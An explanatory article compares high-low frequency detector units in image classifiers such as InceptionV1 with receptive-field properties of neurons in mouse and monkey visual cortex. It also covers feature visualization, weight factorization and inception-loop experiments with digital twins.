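# High-low frequency detectors and other visual features found in both neural networks and the brain

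## Receptive fields, spatial frequency and units in image networks

A high-low frequency detector is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other has only coarse pattern. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article in the online journal Distill, describes fifteen such units in an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs by what they show. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, likened these units to neurons in mouse visual cortex that tend to prefer finer pattern in one part of their receptive field, the area of the scene they respond to, and coarser pattern in the other.

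### Receptive fields

A neuron early in the visual system responds to only a small part of the scene. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, over which one can influence the cell's firing. Sherrington had earlier used the term for the area of the body surface where a stimulus could cause a reflex, and Hartline applied it to light falling on the retina, as described in *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*. Vision scientists measure the size of receptive fields in degrees of visual angle. One degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.

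Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of forty anaesthetized cats while projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen. Of 303 cells, 233 had what they called simple receptive fields. Light in one part of such a field raises the cell's firing rate, light in a neighbouring part suppresses it, and straight parallel boundaries separate the parts. Light over the whole field does almost nothing, because the two effects nearly cancel. The best stimulus is either a slit that just fills one part or an edge that falls exactly on the boundary between two parts, depending on their layout. Rotating the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually cut the response greatly or abolished it, and shifting an edge slightly sideways had much the same effect.

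The remaining 70 cells, which Hubel and Wiesel termed complex, were just as selective for orientation but far more tolerant of position. One fired vigorously in response to a dark horizontal bar anywhere within a field of about 5 by 5 degrees, but stopped when the bar was tilted by more than 10 degrees. Hubel and Wiesel could roughly predict a simple cell's response to a new shape from a map of its excitatory and inhibitory regions, but no such map worked for complex cells.

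The division between simple and complex cells is less sharp than the names suggest. Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of their simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and acknowledged that closer study might have shown some of these to be complex. *Comparison of contrast-dependent phase sensitivity in primary visual cortex* cites later recordings from cats and monkeys in which some neurons behaved like complex cells at high contrast and like simple cells at low contrast.

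### Spatial frequency and the Gabor patch

Both kinds of cell respond well to a grating, a pattern of alternating light and dark bands. One light band and one dark band make a cycle, and the grating's spatial frequency is the number of cycles per degree of visual angle. A grating with 10 cycles across 20 degrees has a spatial frequency of 0.5 cycles per degree, so each cycle is 2 degrees wide. An image network has no viewing distance, so the natural unit is cycles per image width. Photographs mix many spatial frequencies. Fur and small print contain many high frequencies, while a clear sky or an out-of-focus background has mostly low ones.

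How fine a grating counts as fine depends heavily on the animal. The grating in the example above is easy for a person to see but is at the limit of what a mouse can resolve. *An Automated Water Task to Test Visual Discrimination Performance* measured a resolution threshold of 0.50 cycles per degree in nine mice that swam towards gratings on monitors. Neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex prefer much coarser gratings, of about 0.05 cycles per degree, according to *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex*. In the macaque monkey, 76 of 101 neurons that serve the centre of gaze preferred between 1.4 and 5.6 cycles per degree, according to counts that *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* takes from older recordings. When Ding and colleagues speak of high frequencies in their mice, they mean gratings of roughly 0.06 to 0.17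 cycles per degree, which are coarser than any those macaque cells preferred.

A Gabor patch is a grating that fades out smoothly from its centre:

$$G_\psi(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta)}{\lambda}+\psi\right)$$

Here σ sets the size of the patch, θ its orientation and λ the width of one cycle, so the spatial frequency is 1/λ. The phase, ψ, sets where the light and dark bands fall within the patch. The patch looks much like the map of a simple cell, with the positive bands as excitatory regions and the negative bands as inhibitory ones.

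That likeness gives the standard model of a simple cell. Multiply the image $I$ by the Gabor patch point by point, add up the products, and replace a negative total by zero:

$$r_{\text{simple}}=\max(0,\; I\cdot G_\psi)$$

The standard model of a complex cell, the energy model, takes two Gabor patches a quarter of a cycle apart and combines their totals:

$$r_{\text{complex}}=\sqrt{(I\cdot G_{\psi})^2+(I\cdot G_{\psi+90^\circ})^2}$$

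When a grating has both model cells' preferred orientation and frequency but is displaced by a phase φ, the two totals are close to proportional to cos φ and sin φ, as long as the patch is wide enough to hold a few cycles. The simple cell's response follows max(0, cos φ). It peaks when the bands line up, falls to half after a sixth of a cycle, and reaches zero after a quarter. The complex cell's response follows the square root of cos² φ + sin² φ, which is 1 for every φ, so sliding the grating sideways doesn't change it.

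### Selectivity and invariance

Ding and colleagues define a neuron's selectivity as the image features that evoke its strongest responses, and its invariance as the changes to an image that leave a strong response strong. If the two model cells have the same θ, λ and σ, the same grating can drive both to their maximum, but only the complex cell is invariant to phase. Conversely, two complex cells, one for horizontal bands and one for vertical, tolerate the same change but prefer different patterns. A claim that a neuron and a network unit detect the same thing therefore needs evidence that they match in both selectivity and invariance, because a single shared preferred image shows only that they match in selectivity.

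The definition of invariance by response strength suits the first stage of the visual cortex better than the last. In primates, the pathway for recognizing objects runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through intermediate areas such as V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity* gives the usual summary that neurons respond to simple edges in V1, shapes and textures in V4, and specific objects in IT. A neuron in IT often responds less when its preferred object moves or changes size, but its responses to different objects typically keep the same rank order, with the preferred object still producing the strongest response. Such a neuron is not invariant under the definition that Ding and colleagues use for V1. They suggest that higher areas may need a different definition, and the obvious candidate is one based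 on rank order.

Mice have poor acuity, and they also seem to pick out objects differently from monkeys. Luongo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation*, trained animals to touch the side of a screen that held a square figure. When the bands in the figure ran at right angles to those in the background, mice reached 88% correct after seven days. When figure and background had the same kind of irregular texture and could be told apart only by their opposite motion, mice reached about 71% after thirteen days. With longer training, three of four mice scored well, but their performance fell to near chance on new textures because they had memorized the training patterns. Two macaques scored above 90% in every condition within the first session. A finding about boundaries in mouse V1 may still hold in monkeys, but it has to be tested there.

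### Brightness edges and second-order boundaries

The simplest sign of a boundary between two surfaces is a change in average brightness, which a simple cell with one excitatory and one inhibitory half is well suited to detect. Many boundaries have no such change. The two sides of a second-order boundary differ in texture, contrast or spatial frequency but have the same average brightness.

A model simple cell does not pick out the boundary between narrow and broad stripes that average to the same grey. If the cell lies over the boundary and each of its halves covers several stripes, the light and dark stripes average out within each half, so the two halves receive about the same total and the difference is close to zero. A smaller simple cell would respond to individual stripes, but no more at the boundary than elsewhere. To register the boundary, a detector has to measure how much fine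 detail each side holds, regardless of exactly where the stripes fall, and then compare the sides. Measuring detail this way requires the sort of phase invariance that a complex cell has.

Neither kind of boundary is a sure sign of an object. Luongo and colleagues note that a pocket on a garment makes a sharp break in texture where no object ends, while the outline of a camouflaged animal may show no change in brightness, orientation or texture.

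### Units in an image network

The image classifiers in question are convolutional networks. Such a network consists of layers, the first of which takes in the pixels of an image, while each later one takes in the output of the layers before it. A layer contains a number of channels. Each channel has its own small grid of numbers, its weights, and the network applies this grid at every position of the layer's input: it multiplies, adds up, and sets negative totals to zero. That last step is rectification, the same operation as in the model simple cell. For channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$, with weights $w$, a constant $b_k$ and the previous layer's channels $c$, the output is

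$$a_k(x,y)=\max\left(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c,i,j} w_{k,c,i,j}\,a_c(x+i,\,y+j)\right)$$

From here on, "unit" means one channel. Suppose a unit in the first layer has a three-by-three grid of weights, with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right, and a constant of zero. Its output is positive where the image brightens from left to right and zero over an even surface, however bright. Where the image darkens from left to right, the total is negative and rectification sets it to zero. The unit acts like a simple cell that responds to one kind of vertical edge.

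A unit in an image network applies the same weights at every position, so a single unit covers the whole image, while the cortex needs separate neurons with separate connections for each part of the visual field. At any one position, the unit still has a receptive field, which grows with depth. After two layers with three-by-three grids of weights, each output depends on a five-by-five patch of pixels.

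The network learns its weights from labelled photographs, usually from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by content. After each batch of photographs, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the network's errors. The training goal refers only to the labels and does not require the network to detect edges or curves or to resemble a brain, so what the units come to detect depends on the images, the task and the architecture.

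*High-Low Frequency Detectors* studies the network InceptionV1. It identifies each channel by layer name and channel number, so "mixed3a 136" is channel 136 of the layer mixed3a. This layer is about a third of the way through the network, after conv2d2 and before mixed3b.

### Synthesized images and tuning curves

Looking at weights reveals little about a unit several layers deep, and for a neuron in a living brain there are no weights to look at. A more general approach is to search for the image that excites the unit or neuron most. Write $f(x)$ for its response to an image $x$. The search is for

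$$x^*=\arg\max_{x}\; f(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=c$$

where RMS contrast is the standard deviation of the pixel brightnesses. Some limit of this sort is necessary. Doubling the contrast of an image doubles the response of a model simple cell, so without a limit the best image would simply be the one with the most contrast, and there would be no end to it.

The search starts from random noise. At each step the computer calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter $f$, shifts the pixels in the direction that raises $f$, and rescales the image to the permitted contrast. Ding and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps per neuron with the RMS contrast held at 0.25, and they blurred each adjustment slightly to prevent fine speckle. Network researchers call both the procedure and the resulting image feature visualization, while neuroscientists call the image a most exciting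 input, or MEI. For a network unit, $f$ is the network itself, but for a neuron it has to be a model fitted to recordings, because no one can calculate how a living cell's response would change with each pixel.

The image that most excites the model simple cell is its own Gabor patch, scaled to the permitted contrast. The model complex cell responds almost equally to Gabor patches of every phase, so a single search returns one whose phase depends on the starting noise. That image shows the preferred orientation and frequency correctly but doesn't show that phase is irrelevant. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* addresses this by synthesizing a batch of images together, optimizing them both to excite the unit and to differ from one another.

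A tuning curve is the older tool. The experimenter varies one property of a stimulus, holds the rest fixed, and plots the response against that property. Plotted against phase, the curve of a model simple cell has a single hump per cycle, while that of a complex cell is flat, which shows that its response is invariant to phase. However, the experimenter must choose the property beforehand. Ding and colleagues argue that earlier studies of invariance could find only the kinds their designers had thought of, because they relied on gratings or on categories such as faces.

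The stimulus properties held fixed when measuring a neuron's tuning also affect the result. In *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex*, Ayzenshtat, Jackson and Yuste (2016) measured responses to many combinations of orientation and spatial frequency, and found that a neuron's selectivity for orientation depended on the frequency of the grating. Lopsided Gabor-type receptive fields would explain this. A neuron's orientation curve may therefore look quite different between spatial frequencies, which is a good reason to vary both.

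## High-low frequency detectors in image classifiers

InceptionV1 has fifteen high-low frequency detectors among the 256 units of its layer mixed3a. Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and three colleagues describe them in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* and say they had not expected to find such units. They were less surprised by the curve detectors they also found in this network, because neuroscientists had already reported curve detectors in animals and it is easy to guess why a vision system would need them.

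The article belongs to Circuits, a series in Distill whose contributors tried to explain what individual units do by following the weights between them. A circuit here is a set of units and the weights that connect them. *Zoom In* (2020), an earlier article in the series, had already described high-low frequency detectors as a way to find the boundary between foreground and background. One worry about the project was that researchers would recognize only features they already found intuitive. Schubert and colleagues offer these units as evidence to the contrary.

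The count of fifteen is a matter of judgement. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues (2020) sorted 1,056 units into families by looking at synthesized images, photographs and weights. They call the families ad hoc and say that many units got only a few minutes of attention. The high-low frequency detectors got much more, but neither article gives a numerical criterion for membership, and someone else sorting the same layer might well count twelve or twenty.

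### Synthesized images, photographs and tuning curves

Feature visualization starts from noise, so any structure in the finished image is there because it raised the unit's output. For these units, the image always has a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, and only the angle varies. Schubert and colleagues also synthesized deliberately varied images for mixed3a 136, and every one kept the change of frequency. They are "reasonably confident" that these images would have revealed a second preference if the unit had one. That seems fair, though an optimizer can fail to find an unusual image that would also excite the unit.

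As a check that does not depend on the optimizer, Schubert and colleagues searched the ImageNet training set for the crops that excited mixed3a 136 most. Many of these show something sharp and textured against a blurred background, such as the latticework of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head or the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. Others have no such depth. One shows the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, and another shows the text of a watermark, which is not an object in the scene. The unit responds to a change in spatial frequency, which often but not always falls on the edge of an object. Schubert and colleagues therefore distinguish these units from boundary detectors, which appear one layer later.

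All of those crops come from the top of the unit's activation range, so they are biased toward making it look selective. They can't rule out that mixed3a 136 also responds moderately to many other kinds of patterns, which might never appear among its top examples. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, studied the same network with newer tools and warned against looking only at top examples. Gorton instead drew photographs at random from ten bands of activation between zero and the maximum.

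Schubert and colleagues tested the units with synthetic images, which let them control exactly what each image contained. Each image had a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other. They rotated the pattern through the full circle and also varied the ratio between the two frequencies, partly to check that the orientation result did not depend on one choice of frequencies. Each unit responded over a limited range of orientations, and together the ranges cover all 360 degrees. Full coverage is needed because half a turn swaps the pattern's high- and low-frequency sides, so a different unit responds, whereas a line looks the same after half a turn.

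The technical term for this is rotational equivariance. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, use the standard definition

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

where $x$ is the image and $f(x)$ is the list of responses of all the units in the family. On the left, $g$ rotates the image. On the right, it reshuffles the units, so that the response moves from one unit to the unit for the new angle. The equality holds only approximately in a trained network, and some families have holes where a rotated copy is missing. Nothing in the design of InceptionV1 enforces this symmetry. Convolution supplies a copy of each unit at every position, but not at every angle, so training had to produce separate weights for each direction.

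### Where the direction comes from

The high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a may merely pass on or refine signals from units in the previous layer, conv2d2, that already respond to frequency changes in particular directions. Curve detectors in InceptionV1 work much like this, with early detectors for small curves feeding later detectors for larger ones. Alternatively, conv2d2 may have separate units for fine and coarse texture, none of them directional, and the direction may come only from the spatial arrangement of each mixed3a unit's positive and negative weights.

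The weights suggest that the detectors are not built from directional precursors. Most of the strong inputs to mixed3a 110 come from two groups of conv2d2 units. One group has positive weights on the left of the grid and negative weights on the right, and the other has the opposite layout. Schubert and colleagues found that one group responds more strongly to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. They found the same two groups feeding the other detectors, with the weights laid out at other angles. In the article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues use this circuit as their example of the simplest way to get a family of rotated units, which is to rotate one pattern of weights a little further for each unit.

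Sorting weights into groups by eye invites self-deception, so Schubert and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that breaks a large table of numbers into a few components. Let $w_{k,c,i,j}$ be the weight from channel $c$ of conv2d2 to detector $k$ at position $(i,j)$ of the grid. With two components, the approximation is

$$w_{k,c,i,j}\;\approx\; S^{H}_{k,i,j}\,h_c+S^{L}_{k,i,j}\,l_c,\qquad h_c\ge 0,\quad l_c\ge 0$$

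The numbers $h_c$ and $l_c$ give each channel's share in the two components and are the same for all the detectors. Each detector has its own small spatial maps, $S^H$ and $S^L$, which can contain negative values. The factorization is "one-sided" because only the channel shares have to be non-negative. A component can therefore only add channels together, so it cannot mean "fine minus coarse", and any subtraction has to appear in the spatial maps.

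The two-component factorization uses far fewer numbers than the original weights. Conv2d2 has 192 channels, so each detector, with its three-by-three grid, has 1,728 weights. Schubert and colleagues show the maps for six detectors, which have 10,368 weights in total. The factorization replaces these with 108 numbers for the maps and 384 for the channel shares. Schubert and colleagues don't report how closely it reproduces the original weights.

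An image synthesized for one of the two components is a generic fine texture, and an image synthesized for the other is a coarse one, so Schubert and colleagues call them the HF-factor and the LF-factor. Each factor combines several channels. The five largest channel shares run from 0.93 down to 0.55 in the HF-factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the LF-factor. Schubert and colleagues then tested both factors on patterns with one frequency and no boundary, at various rotations and at wavelengths from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it. The responses depended on frequency and varied little with rotation, as expected of inputs without a direction.

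Bright greens and magentas also excite the HF-factor slightly, so it does not measure frequency alone. This may be why the fine side of the synthesized images appears only in those colours.

The spatial maps determine each detector's direction. Where the HF-factor excites a detector, the LF-factor inhibits it, and vice versa, and the two maps are close to mirror images. Unit 181 of conv2d2 looked like an exception among the inputs because it responds to a contrast between textures, so it already has some spatial layout of its own. If mixed3a 70 used that layout, its weights from unit 181 should form a solid positive stripe down the middle. Instead, they follow the pattern of the other high-frequency inputs, with perhaps a slight positive bias overall.

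This analysis simplifies the network. Between conv2d2 and mixed3a, InceptionV1 reduces the number of channels in a narrow intermediate step, rectifies the result, and then applies the three-by-three grid of weights. Schubert and colleagues multiply the weights of the two steps together, ignoring the rectification between them. They do the same across longer stretches, such as when they trace the detectors back to conv2d1. They concede that this linear version is "not a great approximation" of how the network behaves, but think it still gives a reasonable idea of how a later unit would respond if an earlier one fired. They also point out that the narrow step has nearly the same form as their factorization, which might be why the two components are so clean in this network. This can't be the whole explanation, because other networks without the narrow step yield similar components.

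### A worked example in one dimension

A toy detector makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not use the network's own weights. Split the receptive field into a left half and a right half. Let $H$ be the strength of fine pattern in a half and $L$ the strength of coarse pattern, both measured without regard to phase, as in the model complex cell. A detector for fine pattern on the left and coarse pattern on the right computes

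$$s=(H_{\text{left}}-L_{\text{left}})+(L_{\text{right}}-H_{\text{right}}),\qquad r=\max(0,\,s)$$

Give a pattern at normal contrast a strength of 1.

| Left half | Right half | s | Response r |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | coarse | 2 | 2 |
| fine | fine | 0 | 0 |
| coarse | coarse | 0 | 0 |
| coarse | fine | −2 | 0 |
| fine | blank | 1 | 1 |
| fine, at double contrast | fine | 1 | 1 |

Uniform texture produces no response because excitation from one half of the detector cancels inhibition from the other. This cancellation depends on symmetric weights, and Schubert and colleagues found nearly symmetric maps. If fine pattern counted for 1 on the left but only −0.5 on the right, a uniform fine texture would leave a response of 0.5, and the detector would fire all over a lawn.

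The response also falls as the boundary moves off centre. If the coarse pattern covers the whole right side and half of the left, $s$ is (0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 0) = 1.

The last two rows of the table show a weakness in the toy detector. It gives half its full response to fine texture beside a blank area, and the same to a step in contrast with no change in frequency. It is unclear whether the real units do this. The synthetic stimuli in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* varied orientation and the ratio of the two frequencies, so they do not show how the units respond to a difference in contrast alone.

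### Use in boundary detection

The next layer, mixed3b, has 480 units. For each unit, Schubert and colleagues calculated the overall strength of its connections from all the high-low frequency detectors by taking the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Of the twenty units with the strongest connections, eight help detect boundaries of some kind. The detectors also feed into units for bumps, divots, line-like and curve-like shapes, and a few textures. Eight out of twenty is suggestive, but it is hard to interpret because the article does not give the share of boundary detectors in the whole layer.

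Single cases show how the connection works. Unit 345 of mixed3b responds to vertical boundaries between objects. It gets strong positive weights from high-low frequency detectors for vertical boundaries, and these weights are about the same whether the fine side is on the left or on the right. In terms of the toy detector, one input carries max(0, s) and its opposite number carries max(0, −s). Their sum is

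$$\max(0,s)+\max(0,-s)=|s|$$

which is 2 for a boundary with either polarity and 0 for uniform texture. The network does something similar with brightness two layers after the pixels. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* describes units in conv2d1 that respond to an edge whichever side is dark, because they add up Gabor filters with opposite signs.

Discarding the polarity makes sense for a boundary detector. If a bird is in focus against a blurred hedge, the high-frequency side is on the right at the bird's left edge and on the left at its right edge, but both are edges of the bird. Besides frequency, unit 345 uses brightness edges, colour contrast and the ends of lines.

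Negative weights are also useful. Unit 314, which responds to a double boundary, is strongly inhibited by detectors whose angle would mean a break where the object should continue, so a frequency change in the wrong place counts as evidence against the shape.

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* argues that training creates a feature only if later layers can use it, and proposes that boundary detectors are the "goal" of the high-low frequency detectors. The connections between these units fit that idea but don't prove it. A large weight shows how much one unit could influence another, but the actual influence also depends on how often the first unit is active and whether other inputs carry the same information. Unit 345 has many other inputs, so it might work almost as well without the high-low frequency detectors.

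The usual way to find out what the fifteen units contribute to the network is to set their output to zero, which is called ablation, and measure what happens to the boundary detectors and to the classifier's accuracy. Schubert and colleagues report no ablation, so their evidence about what the units respond to is much stronger than their evidence about what the units contribute.

### Features that no single unit shows

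The discussion so far treats the single unit as the natural thing to study, which may be wrong because many units respond to several unrelated patterns. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents features as combinations of units, which lets it hold more features than it has units. If this explanation is right, the number of high-low frequency features in the layer could differ from the number of detector units, which is fifteen.

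Gorton looked for such hidden features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild the activations of a layer from a longer list of candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at one position in the image, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is the combination of units that represents the feature. For the part of mixed3a that Gorton studied, there were eight candidate features for every unit.

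The known curve detectors leave gaps at some orientations, and the autoencoder found features that fill several of them. It also split units that had seemed to be single features. One of these is unit 376 of mixed3b, among the four object boundary detectors that Schubert and colleagues use to show where the high-low frequency signal goes. In Gorton's analysis, it splits into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. The high-low frequency detectors might feed one of these more than the other, and the weights onto unit 376 as a whole would not show it.

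Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples but no systematic count. The report covers mixed3a but does not discuss the high-low frequency detectors, so it does not show whether any of the fifteen would split in the same way. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies a related method to later layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, and measures how far features concentrate in one of each layer's parallel branches. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* lists four larger-scale high-low frequency detectors in mixed4a but does not discuss them further.

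### The same units in other networks

Schubert and colleagues also found similar units in three other image classifier architectures. They stress that these are individual units, not combinations of units built to resemble the ones in InceptionV1. Depth in the table is the layer's position divided by the number of layers.

| Network | Layer | Depth | Fine and coarse components found in the weights |
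|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% | yes |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% | yes |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% | not reported |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% | yes |
| InceptionV3 | Conv2d_4a | not reported | yes |

The detectors appear at similar depths even though these networks differ a lot in their total number of layers. In each network, the family covers every direction. In the networks where Schubert and colleagues repeated the factorization, they again found a fine component and a coarse one with nearly symmetric maps. The networks therefore also compute the feature in similar ways, which is harder to attribute to chance than a resemblance between synthesized images.

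The cause of the agreement is less clear. These are all convolutional networks, and ImageNet is the standard training set for them. Many ImageNet categories, including birds and insects, consist largely of photographs with a sharp subject in front of a blurred background, so detecting the change from sharp to blurred helps locate the object to be labelled. The detectors could recur because of something general about vision or because of how people take photographs.

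Schubert and colleagues found candidate detectors for three directions (down-up, left-right and up-down) in a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes. This is weaker evidence than a full family would be, and photographs of scenes still come from lenses that leave part of the picture out of focus. They accept that a network trained on synthetic images might not develop such units. Training the same architecture on rendered scenes with everything in focus would better test whether the detectors depend on that blur.

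Thirteen months before the Distill article, Entezari and Bair's *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (2019) independently described units in AlexNet that respond to a boundary between a sharp region and a blurred one, calling them blur-contrast boundary units. The Distill article does not cite their preprint. Entezari and Bair also came to the subject from a different direction, starting with neurons in area V4 of the macaque that respond best to slightly blurred shapes and asking what such neurons might be for.

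They gave AlexNet the same kind of stimuli that an earlier team had used on the monkeys, 362 shapes at seven levels of blur each. In the second convolutional layer, seven units met their strict criterion for preferring blur, and only one of these was a blur-contrast boundary unit. They explain that the test is poor at finding such units because blurring a whole shape raises the response in the part of the receptive field that prefers blur and lowers it in the part that prefers sharp detail, so the total response may hardly change or even fall.

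Entezari and Bair therefore used another method to examine all 256 units of the layer. For each unit, they took the ten image patches, out of about 36 million, that excited it most and the ten that suppressed it most. In unit 41, a clear example, the exciting patches have a blurred or blank region at the lower left and fine texture at the upper right, and the suppressing patches have the reverse. Similarly, the toy detector gives −2 before rectification when its two sides are swapped. Unit 41 may also respond to brightness, since its exciting patches tend to run from light to dark in the same direction. Judging by eye, Entezari and Bair put 36 units in this class and thought that another 16 belonged to it secondarily.

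Entezari and Bair's proportion, 36 of 256, is more than twice what Schubert and colleagues found in mixed3a. The difference is hard to interpret because both figures depend on visual judgment and the networks differ. Entezari and Bair also found it hard to tell blurred regions from blank ones, so some of their units may respond to texture next to a blank region, like the toy detector in the fifth row of the table.

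They ended by predicting that animals may well have similar neurons in the visual cortex, since a network that learns only to label photographs develops such units. They thought V4 was the most important place to look, but they did not expect the search to be easy. An experimenter recording from an awake monkey can show it only a small number of images, and a shape with the same blur all over is a poor choice for testing a neuron that responds to blur on one side and sharp detail on the other.

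## Finding the images that excite a recorded neuron

Every study of this kind can show a neuron only a limited number of images, a problem that worried Entezari and Bair. Even a small grey picture of 64 by 36 pixels has 2,304 brightness values that can vary independently. In the mouse experiments of Ding and colleagues, a recording session had 6,000 presentations of about 0.9 seconds each, or an hour and a half of viewing, which covers a tiny fraction of the possible pictures.

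Experimenters therefore used to test only gratings, which have few enough properties to test in one session, or categories such as faces. But a neuron will respond most strongly to some image in the chosen set even if an image outside it would excite the neuron more. For example, a neuron that responds best to fine texture beside a plain area will still respond to some grating more than to the others, and its tuning curve may not show that a better stimulus exists.

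The inception loop searches for these images on a computer. Experimenters record neurons' responses to thousands of photographs and fit a network, called a digital twin of the neurons, to predict those responses. They use the network to find images that should excite a neuron, then show those images to the animal to test whether they do.

### From recording to digital twin

Ding and colleagues used mice whose excitatory neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when the cell fires. Each mouse stood awake on a treadmill with its head held still while a microscope scanned neurons in the upper layers of V1 about eight times a second. The mouse saw 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs, 5,000 of them once and the other 100 ten times each. Each photograph appeared for half a second, with a blank grey screen between photographs. The researchers reduced each neuron's activity between 50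 and 550 milliseconds after an image appeared to a single number, so the method ignores how the response develops over time.

The twin has a core that all the neurons share and a separate readout for each neuron. The core is a three-layer convolutional network with 157,920 parameters that turns a photograph into feature maps. Each readout uses 579 parameters to compute a weighted sum of the features at one location in those maps. Responses to a few thousand photographs would be too little data to train a deep network for one neuron, but the shared core can learn from the responses of thousands of neurons. Ding and colleagues trained the core on neural responses, not object labels, so its features don't come from an image classifier.

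Mice can't practically be trained to hold their gaze, and they run when they feel like it. A camera follows the pupil, and a small network called the shifter converts its position into a displacement of all the receptive fields. Another network, the modulator, converts running speed and pupil dilation into a gain for each neuron. Leaving out the different spatial scales that each readout uses, the predicted response of neuron $n$ to image $x$ is

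$$\hat r_n=g_n\left[1+\mathrm{ELU}\big(w_n\cdot \Phi(x)_{p_n+\Delta}+a_n\big)\right]$$

where $\Phi(x)$ stands for the core's feature maps, $p_n$ for the neuron's location in them, $\Delta$ for the shift due to eye movement, $w_n$ and $a_n$ for the readout's weights and constant, and $g_n$ for the gain. The function ELU leaves positive totals alone and squeezes negative ones into the range between −1 and 0, which keeps the predicted response positive.

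Overnight, the computer trains four copies of this network from different random starts, averages their predictions, and synthesizes images for chosen neurons. The next day, the experimenters find the same cells again. They accept a match only if the positions are within 10 micrometres of each other, the two days' responses to the 100 repeated photographs have a correlation of at least 0.42, and a person who compares the cells' appearance approves it. On average, 56% of the tested neurons in a scan passed.

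### How accurate the twins are

A neuron responds differently each time it sees the same image, so even a perfect model would not correlate perfectly with the recordings. Ding and colleagues allow for this by dividing the observed correlation by an estimate of the highest one that any model could reach:

$$\mathrm{CC}_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\mathrm{CC}_{\text{abs}}}{\mathrm{CC}_{\max}},\qquad \mathrm{CC}_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{N\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)-\overline{\mathrm{Var}(y)}}{(N-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)}}$$

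$\mathrm{CC}_{\text{abs}}$ is the ordinary correlation, across the 100 held-out photographs, between the twin's predictions and the neuron's responses averaged over $N=10$ showings. $\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)$ is the variance of these averages across photographs, and $\overline{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$ is the variance across photographs for a single showing, averaged over the showings. The fraction under the square root estimates the share of the variance in the averaged responses that comes from the images.

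Suppose that noise causes four times as much variance in a neuron's response to a single showing as the images do. Averaging ten showings cuts the noise variance to 0.4 times the image variance, so the images account for 1/1.4 of the total and $\mathrm{CC}_{\max}$ is $\sqrt{1/1.4} \approx 0.85$. A twin with a raw correlation of 0.60 then has a normalized correlation of 0.71.

That is also the median that Ding and colleagues report for 33,714 neurons from fourteen mice, and describe as comparable to the best models of mouse V1. Its square is 0.50, so for a typical neuron the twin captures about half of the variation that the images cause. Better predictions may be possible. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* (Deng, Schwendeman and Guan, 2024) reports gains of 15% to 30% over existing models when predicting across animals. Its model ranked first in SENSORIUM 2022,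 a competition to predict responses in mouse V1.

A model's accuracy on held-out photographs is weak evidence of its accuracy on synthesized images, which can be unlike anything in the training set. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) notes that models trained on natural videos predict responses to other natural videos well but perform poorly on artificial stimuli. The synthesized images therefore have to be shown to the animal while the neuron's response is recorded.

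### Earlier searches in mice and monkeys

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) ran the first inception loop in mouse V1 to test whether Gabor patches, the classical stimulus, excite neurons there most. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, they synthesized one most exciting input (MEI) per neuron and compared it with the best Gabor patch found using the digital twin. Of 150 neurons in one mouse, 131 responded more strongly to the MEI. The difference was statistically significant for 93 of them, while only two neurons responded significantly more strongly to the Gabor patch. Many of the MEIs had corners, checkerboards or irregular dots.

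In the same year, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) also used model-based synthesis successfully in monkeys, in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*. They used a deep network to design images that made recording sites in area V4 fire above the levels that occur naturally. A model that had only learned which photographs a site responds to probably could not do this.

Experimenters can also search without a fitted model, as Ponce and colleagues did in 2019. The method, which Xiao and Kreiman (2020) describe in *XDream*, combines a genetic algorithm with a generative network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The experimenters show a monkey a batch of pictures, and the algorithm keeps and recombines the lists whose pictures caused the most firing to make the next batch. Over many rounds, this produced pictures that strongly excited neurons in macaque visual cortex.

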